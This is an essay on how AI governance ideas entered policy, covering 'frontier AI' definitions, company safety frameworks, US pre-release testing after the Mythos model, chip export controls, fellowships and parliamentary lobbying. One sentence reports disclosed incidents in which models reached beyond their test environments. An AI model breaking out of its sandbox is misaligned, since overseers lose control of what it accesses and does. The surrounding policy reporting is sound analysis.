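AI researchers had used "frontier" loosely for the leading edge of their field before anyone defined it for regulators. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, defined frontier models as highly capable general models that might pose severe risks to public safety. It proposed safety standards, reporting duties and some means of enforcing both, possibly including licences. Several of the group worked at universities and think tanks, and others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

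Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. They defined a frontier model as one that is more capable than the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks, but they didn't require it to be dangerous.

The British government was then preparing the first international summit on AI safety. In April it had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, using a term Stanford academics coined in 2021. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. For the summit, officials defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The same phrase appears in the companies' definition from three months earlier, so British officials probably worked from that text or something very close to it. In November, 28 countries and the European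 Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park with nearly the same definition.

| Date | Document | What made a model "frontier" |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Paper by Anderljung and colleagues | It might threaten public safety |
| July 2023 | Companies' announcement of the Frontier Model Forum | It exceeded the most advanced existing models |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | It matched or exceeded the most advanced models |
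| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it |
| June 2026 | President Trump's executive order | Its hacking abilities exceeded a classified threshold |

Company staff helped to write the first of these definitions, and companies alone wrote the second, which governments then largely adopted. The comparison suited the companies because it directed regulators' attention to a few future models and away from the products the companies were already selling. It also suited governments because they could invite a developer to a summit without first proving that its model was dangerous.

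But the word itself may not have mattered much, because the idea that a few very capable models need rules of their own spread further than the name did. President Biden's 2023 order regulated "dual-use foundation models" and the EU settled on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but both singled out the largest models.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's public account of which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies," in which a developer states in advance which capabilities its safeguards can handle. If a model exceeds those capabilities, the developer stops deploying or scaling up until the safeguards improve.

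Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation of the idea. Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. Credit for an idea is rarely this direct, although Anthropic had reason to show it had taken outside advice.

The British government then brought the idea to other companies. It asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and in October it issued a list of recommended practices that began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

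In July 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models committed its signatories to a "Safety and Security Framework". That September, SB 53 legally required large developers to publish a framework.

The commitment to stop weakened between METR's proposal and SB 53. It was central to the proposal, and the companies in Seoul accepted it for extreme cases. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but it lets the developer choose its own thresholds and doesn't set any level of danger at which the developer must stop. Weiss described this kind of lost qualification, and here the loss favoured the companies.

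Once lawmakers think of safety as a document that each company writes, they are likely to ask whether the document should be public and who should check it, and less likely to ask whether a public authority should set the limits. But the evidence that frameworks narrowed the debate is mixed. SB 1047 also relied on company protocols, yet it required a shutdown capability and banned dangerous releases.

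### Attention to ethics without much policy

A concept can become common in official documents and still change few policies. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He found striking attention to ethics, perhaps more than in any earlier field of technology policy. But the events and statistics the documents cited as reasons to act overwhelmingly concerned economic benefits and competition with other countries. Most of the proposed solutions were traditional, such as research funding, better access to data and training for skilled workers.

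Among ethical concerns, privacy, transparency and trust got significant attention, but often as a means to something else. For example, officials wanted AI to be trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. Fairness, inequality and human rights got somewhat less attention. Calls for public participation were almost universal, but most concrete recommendations gave the work to experts from industry or government.

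Schiff offers some tentative explanations. Privacy problems seem to have engineering fixes, so an agency can propose something definite. Reducing inequality could conflict with rapid innovation, a goal with strong support in American politics. Agencies also interpret broad ethical statements through their existing habits and powers. A research centre that promotes "trustworthy AI" may therefore get a commerce department to adopt the phrase, but the department may use it to mean AI that is good for sales.

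The documents are strategies that the government had singled out as important, and they end in 2020, before ChatGPT. They record what officials were willing to write, which is only indirect evidence of how they thought. They also can't show whether officials got their ethical language from researchers, campaigners or the press.

### Counting lawmakers' words

Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, reports that 40 current members of Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In early 2023, a handful had. He estimates that only about three members were pushing for safety even if it hurt them somewhat politically.

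Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA and uses the figures to argue for more advocacy, adds that the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. This doesn't fit his other figures, which show growth from five members to 40 between early 2023 and July 2026. That is three doublings in about 40 months, or an average of more than a year per doubling. The faster rate could describe only part of the period. Either way, the count includes any public discussion, and members could have got the idea from many sources besides research, including company executives who warned about their own products.

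CeSIA also searched 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risk. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one.

These figures partly reflect the choice of search terms. The search matched exact strings, so "cyber" would also catch "cybersecurity" and "cyberattack", but a search for the spelled-out term would miss a submission that used only "AGI". After a reader objected, Segerie accepted that roughly 107 submissions (about 7%) raised loss-of-control concerns. He found only about ten that explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. The single match for "takeover" is therefore weak evidence of how many people worry about losing control of AI, though fears of extinction do seem rare in these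 submissions.

The phrase "red lines" was much more popular, with over 200 submissions calling for them. Metzinger had used the same phrase in 2019 about the EU's guidelines. It may have spread partly because people who disagree about which uses of AI to ban can all support it. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for red lines. The text referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but never named one, because its authors worried that officials would dismiss a letter naming a risk they didn't believe in.

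### The return of pre-release testing

In 2026, the Trump administration revived an idea it had rejected. On March 20, it published a legislative framework intended largely to give American AI companies free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* In early April, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos model because the model could find and exploit software flaws.

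Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector.

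By early May, the government was returning to testing models before release. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute from the Biden administration, had agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further, saying developers should have to prove their models safe, "just like an FDA drug".

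Officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. On May 21, Trump postponed the signing while the executives he had invited were travelling to Washington. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the postponement to calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the testing, so the industry was divided.

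Trump signed a weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on their hacking abilities.

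Ten days later, the government went much further. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict all access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had already released to the public. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to address security risks proactively and work with the government on future releases, according to Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

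The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that creates no legal duties and relies mainly on the companies to check themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

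By November the government's own testing centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Did the analysis or the event do the work?

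The event determined the timing. On March 20 the administration wanted little regulation, and within about two months it was drafting a testing order. Nobody has pointed to a report from those weeks that could explain the change. Rinehart, who had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, quotes someone from national security who laughed and told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

Earlier analysis probably had more effect on what the government did. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of models, and the institute that Biden's government set up for such testing survived as CAISI. Lawfare describes the shelved order as largely an extension of CAISI's existing agreements with developers, plus some coordination between agencies. When the opportunity to act came, the proposal was easier to use than a paper because it already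 existed as an office with staff, contracts and more than 40 completed evaluations.

However, testing a dangerous product before selling it is an old idea, and Hassett took his version from drug regulation. An administration with no AI research to draw on might well have proposed something similar, but it would have struggled to carry out the tests. Developing evaluations therefore seems to have contributed more than the general recommendation to use them.

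The event was also partly connected to the analysis. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it had found the model's abilities dangerous, and it had had a public policy of looking for such abilities since 2023. Without that practice, it might have released Mythos as an ordinary product, and officials would have learned about the danger later, perhaps from an attack. If so, the idea of a safety framework helped produce the alarm as well as the response. This is speculative, since a company with no such policy might also have noticed that its model could break into banks' computer systems.

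Mythos also revived only part of the idea. CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but the June order defines covered models by hacking ability alone. The broader September accord includes biological and chemical threats and calls on companies to ensure that their models don't break into other systems. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

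Segerie cites the activist Holly Elmore's explanation that an event changes people's minds only if it provides information they already believe would confirm a danger, they recognise it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step. Hacking met these conditions because officials already feared hackers, banks could quickly see the threat, and software companies could start patching. Loss of control met none of them for most officials. When Segerie met ministers' advisers in Europe, Mythos helped him raise hacking, but the conversation stopped there, and some advisers asked whether the model was just hype.

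The June restrictions suggest that adopting an idea is not enough if nobody has yet built the process. The order had given agencies 60 days to design the testing framework, so it didn't exist when the Commerce Department restricted Mythos on June 12. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that officials without prepared options will either crack down or do nothing, and recommends working on biological threats and open-source models before a crisis. This fits what happened, although the department might have restricted Mythos even with a finished framework, because a voluntary process gives it no power to stop a release.

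Opponents of the order also drew on established concepts. Its drafters included a disclaimer that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. But Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would become a licensing regime in practice, according to a Politico report cited by Kahn. Trump explained the delay by saying that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. "Licensing" and "the race with China" had been standard terms in the debate for years, and critics could use either one to reject the order in a sentence without discussing how the tests would work.

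These concepts limited the options only temporarily. On November 10, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that deployment would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days for a review, which could be extended by another 30. The 30-day figure was a political compromise in June, with no published analysis of how long a test takes. It may have reappeared by coincidence, since 30 days is a common legal deadline, but the 10^26 threshold also began as a convenient figure that later drafters reused.

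### Bad ideas spread too

Wrong ideas spread the same way as right ones, so Weiss rejected the assumption that the truth will win out if research is left to circulate. According to AcaWiki's summary of her argument, sensational findings can get more attention than important ones, and advocates of almost any policy can find some research to support it. Nobody reviews an idea when it enters common use, and by then it has usually lost the citation needed to check it.

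Hassett's comparison with drugs is a mild example. It reasonably suggests that a developer should test a powerful product before selling it. But a drug trial tests a fixed substance against a known disease, whereas Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that users of an open-source model can remove its safeguards after release. An official who thinks of approval in medical terms may expect more certainty than AI tests can provide.

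"Superintelligence" has changed more completely in meaning. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes his explanation that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of the technology and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

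The order gives "super intelligence" the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already had, so a federal report can now use the term for a program that sorts job applications. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although its job is to evaluate systems that already exist.

A word count of federal documents would show a sudden surge of official interest in superintelligence, but a search for the one-word spelling would miss it entirely. The order also asked for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days. If Congress adopts a broad definition, lawmakers who later want rules for systems that far exceed human abilities will need another term for those systems.

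## Does expertise travel better in people than in papers?

Technical knowledge about AI is harder to spread through government than a new name for the technology, which people can adopt without learning how it works. One common view is that this knowledge reaches government mainly through people, such as fellows in congressional offices, researchers whom agencies hire or borrow, and experts who brief lawmakers in person.

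Expertise probably travels better in people, partly because a paper addresses the questions its author had in mind, and officials often have different ones. The Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* reports that when Oxford researchers briefed British parliamentarians on AI, the same evidence led some to ask about national security and others about skills or infrastructure. An expert in the room can respond to each of these questions. Trust is also easier to build in person, because an aide who can't judge a preprint can still judge a colleague after a few months of working together.

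An expert on a lawmaker's staff hears about a decision before it is made and may write the first draft. Staff time may matter as much as knowledge, as it seemed to in the American cities that stopped using successful letters. A fellow paid by an outside source gives an office more staff time.

Citation counts miss most of this influence. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper on chip performance, joins the Commerce Department and puts a figure from the paper into a draft rule. The rule will probably cite the law that authorises it but not the paper. Some expert writing never becomes public. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that RAND's Jeff Alstott had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers, and had asked the recipients of an email to keep it off the public internet. Privately shared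 proposals can also fail, and Congress has not adopted a licensing system.

It can also be unclear whether the paper influenced policy or only its author did. Officials who can ask the author a question may never need to read the paper, and its main effect may have been to get the author hired.

### Fellowships and borrowed staff

The Horizon Fellowship pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Fellows earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to a notice posted by Rutgers University. The fellowship began as a programme of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded RAND's work on AI, and the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs it. The first class, in 2022, had 15 people. By mid-2025 there were more than 85 fellows and alumni (Horizon Institute for Public Service's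 *2026 Horizon Fellowship*).

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main funders. Most of the rest came through organisations that manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

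TechCongress, an older programme, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress, including 15 in January 2026. Its *About Us* page states that it takes no corporate money, gets no more than a quarter of its budget from any one funder, and has recently placed equal numbers of fellows with each party. The Knight Foundation gave it $2.25 million in 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021).

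Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The home institution usually keeps paying the person's salary, and the agency may reimburse it. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that tech executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration this way. The number of AI specialists on loan is hard to establish because agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office.

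Many fellows stay in government. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Of TechCongress's first 130 fellows, 35 became congressional staff, including one who advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, according to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Some would surely have entered government anyway, since applicants are already interested in it. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors in its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It found that fellows credited the programme with influencing their decision to enter public service, but judged it too early to be confident about the programme's effect on careers.

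### The chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Those who think expertise travels through people often cite this rule, because several of the officials behind it had come from one think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In 2020, Buchanan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. That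 September, CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment to a House committee.

By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. Matheny oversaw technology policy at the White House, and Chhabra ran the technology staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Chris McGuire joined them from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress that had also recommended controls.

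The NSC's technology staff settled on an approach by the summer of 2021 and had a plan for chip controls by the end of the year, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China strategy (2026). Turning the plan into a rule took most of another year. Treasury officials expected China to catch up even with the controls, and thought the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies kept relying on American technology. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied hard against them. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls a colleague's remark that "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice."

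Then in August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises. One official told Carnegie that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". This was the kind of policy window Kingdon described, and the proposal had been ready for months.

### What the research contributed

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that CSET and the national commission were the two most influential outside institutions on these policies. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), which strongly opposes the controls, claims that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that officials well placed to write the rule had advocated such restrictions while at CSET. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, since it shows only that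 the people involved knew the research.

Earlier actions by the first Trump administration also contributed. It restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines. McGuire himself credits both the analysts, who had found a weak point in China's supply chain, and the Trump administration, which had shown that the government had the legal tools to exploit it.

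The new officials may also have been hired to carry out a policy that their superiors already wanted. Before Biden took office, they were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Hiring people with well-known views is a little like a minister appointing a sympathetic panel. The officials' papers could have persuaded the incoming leadership earlier, but the published accounts don't establish this.

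The research entered the debate most clearly as an answer to the Treasury. CSET and the commission had found that China would struggle to make its own advanced chips because it lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment, which depended on American technology. This finding supported the NSC's case, but it may not have decided the matter. According to Carnegie Endowment interviews, Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives, a view he could have reached without reading about supply chains.

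The policy also departed from the published advice. The CSET reports had called for action by the United States and its allies, but the White House went ahead before Japan and the Netherlands agreed. They followed in January 2023. The experts in government didn't get every technical detail right. Nvidia designed two slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China until the Commerce Department banned them in October 2023. Buchanan now says the 2022 rule should have used the measure of chip performance that closed this gap a year later.

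The CSET alumni probably had more effect on how soon and how broadly the government acted than on whether it restricted chips at all. The rule came out weeks before ChatGPT, when few politicians paid much attention to AI. Without officials who already believed that computing power was decisive, the administration might have waited until Nvidia had sold China many more of its best chips. This judgement is tentative. Officials developed the rule largely in secret, and the two fullest accounts rely heavily on interviews with people who worked on the policy, some of whom are proud of it. An investigator would need the internal drafts and memos to compare the rule with CSET's papers.

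An idea can easily spread inside government without being cited. At a Christmas party in 2021, for example, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, since it was planning to use it against China. The government did so after Russia invaded Ukraine two months later.

Government can lose expertise when the people who have it leave. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut back the NSC, and in August it reversed a ban on selling certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. A former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". More experts might not have prevented the deal, because Nvidia's chief executive was negotiating directly with the president. Pirate Wires looked at where 35 former Biden AI policy staff had gone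 and found that most of the leading ones were at universities and think tanks, and some were in the AI industry.

### Did funders buy influence?

In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon fellows were working for three senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about catastrophic risks from future AI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. The AI researcher Deborah Raji worried that attention to future dangers would displace work on present harms such as bias, and that licensing would protect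 the largest companies.

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to four agencies about the issue. Biden's executive order had assigned agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House reported completing them after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz inferred that agencies must have borrowed AI staff from outside organisations (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*). They may have, but existing employees could also have done much of the work. Cruz also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, although his main example was Moskovitz, who was paying for fellows as a philanthropist. That November, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee's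 *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*).

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to Politico that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policies, select for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy denied that financial interests motivated its funders or grantees. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing.

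Some evidence supports these replies. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices and six with Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

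Buchanan's case shows why it matters who paid. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary during the White House assignment and that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. So taxpayers covered the salary, though Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. CSET's early work on export controls came before Anthropic's founding in 2021, so it can't have been meant to help that company.

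None of this shows that a funder told a fellow what to write, but a funder can have influence without giving instructions. If a foundation pays for 15 experts on catastrophic risk and nobody pays for experts on discrimination in hiring, congressional offices will find it easier to learn about catastrophic risk. Supervision by the host office doesn't solve this, even if every fellow is scrupulous. Zwetsloot's best defence is that corporate lobbyists can more easily overpower offices without technical staff, and that he would prefer the government to have enough experts of its own.

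### What would show that a fellow changed a decision?

A small example unrelated to AI shows the kind of evidence that would help. Ohio State University's *A summer inside a congressional office* (2026) describes a student fellow who wrote a memo on whether Representative Emilia Sykes should cosponsor a bill. The decision wasn't obvious beforehand, and Sykes cosponsored the bill after the memo was written, so the memo may have mattered. To be more confident, an investigator would want to know what the memo recommended, whether Sykes read it, and what the senior staff already thought.

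The claims in the funding dispute need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow changed a decision | The office changes its position after the fellow's memo and for the reasons the memo gave | The office had promised the same policy before the fellow arrived |
| A funder directed a fellow | Messages about what a bill should say | Fellows with the same funder work for opposing policies, as their offices wish |
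| A funder changed what Congress pays attention to | Offices with fellows take up the funder's subjects more often than similar offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one | The two groups take up those subjects equally often |

Writing a provision doesn't prove that the writer's expertise influenced it. TechCongress's founder wrote on a New America site that TechCongress fellows had authored the technology provisions in pandemic relief packages. If so, they had a great deal of access to the text. But a senator may tell a fellow exactly what to write, and another aide might have written much the same clause if the fellow hadn't been there.

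If more offices request fellows than a programme can supply, it could assign some fellows by lottery. If 40% of offices without a fellow introduced an AI bill and 60% of those with one did, a trial would need roughly 95 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 fellows a year, this would take more than six years. Even then, the trial would show only that fellows led offices to introduce more bills, and the reason could be their extra labour rather than their expertise.

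### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

Experts can also brief lawmakers without joining their staff. The advocacy group ControlAI, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has done this on an unusually large scale in the United Kingdom. Since late 2024, it has asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

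By May 5, 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by lgonza. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, about half of them in the House of Commons, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had worked on the campaign and held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support the cause signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings with different lawmakers would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the signatories probably signed without a meeting or already agreed.

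The writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest, though that ranking depends partly on what they counted. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, compared with ControlAI's 46 or so in 16 months. But the Pledge began with wide public support and well-connected leaders, while ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts.

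In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, the ControlAI adviser García Martínez writes that in-person briefings were necessary because British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who don't have time to find and interpret technical papers. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what an individual lawmaker could do, and García Martínez now raises practical steps earlier in the conversation.

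Signing a public statement is a stronger commitment than clicking a link in an email. But the statement asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate, so many signatories may have favoured regulation already. ControlAI also did not set aside a group of unbriefed lawmakers for comparison.

An amendment proposed in March 2026 is more specific evidence of influence. The MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 other MPs sponsored it. It would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report that considers superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. The group seems to have affected the wording of a proposed law, but the Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who can propose an amendment but usually can't pass it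 without the government's support. Ministers hear far more often from industry.

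## Should AI governance researchers work differently?

ControlAI collected its 125 signatures with about three full-time staff. Far more people in AI governance write reports for a living, and some of their colleagues think this is a mistake. Even some people who defend the research think most of its value comes from something other than the reports.

### What research produces besides papers

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, who then directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described two ways of valuing research. Under the "product model", a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question. This suits vaccine research, because everybody knows what a finished vaccine should do. Dafoe estimated that written answers account for only about 20% of the value of AI governance research. Under his "field-building model", the rest comes mainly from how the work helps the people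 involved learn the subject, earn enough standing for officials to listen to them, and train junior colleagues who may later advise governments.

Dafoe preferred it because researchers can't foresee the decisions that will matter. He predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". He compared the problem to nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American bargaining, espionage, technical details and the people in the room. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for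 it badly. An expert whom the negotiators trusted might have dealt with all this in a way that no paper from the 1930s could.

The chip export controls, which former CSET staff helped develop from inside government, fit this account well. But Dafoe's estimate is a guess, and it would be hard to measure, since the CSET staff's published work was probably part of why they got their government jobs. Dafoe thought researchers might still do best by concentrating on writing good papers, because the other benefits come from doing so. His model therefore has more bearing on how funders should judge research than on how researchers should work.

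A funder can defend any unread paper as training for its author, which makes failure hard to detect. A fairer test of that defense would compare the later careers of people who narrowly won research posts with those of people who narrowly missed them.

### The case for more advocates

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for strict AI safety laws and closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Green-Lowe (2025) argued in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, that the field wrongly put research ahead of advocacy. From public websites and LinkedIn pages, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

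He has not published the list, so most readers can't check his individual judgments, though he offered to consider sharing it privately with people who had a good reason to see it. He also left out his own group's ten staff and the 22 at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting his own staff as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it to about 4.0. Both figures are consistent with his claim that there are at least three researchers per advocate.

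Green-Lowe ranks work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. A government that passes a law is zero steps away, and an advocate who persuades it is one step away. Drafting a bill is two steps away, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three, and general theory is at least four. Work further away matters only if somebody closer to the decision uses it. A large field benefits from having some people who specialize in research, but a very small one would do better if everyone worked directly on changing policy.

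He describes many proposals as "orphaned", meaning that researchers have published the idea but nobody has drafted it properly or taken it to politicians. His list of eleven includes a crisis hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents, and a clause committing AI companies to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. The Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the clause in 2020, and five years later, as far as he knew, nobody had written the text that a company would add to its charter.

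Drafting legislation can also expose problems that writing a general paper would not. When Green-Lowe's group wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. Employees of NIST, the federal standards agency, told the group that they did not want an enforcement role, which a literature review would probably not have revealed.

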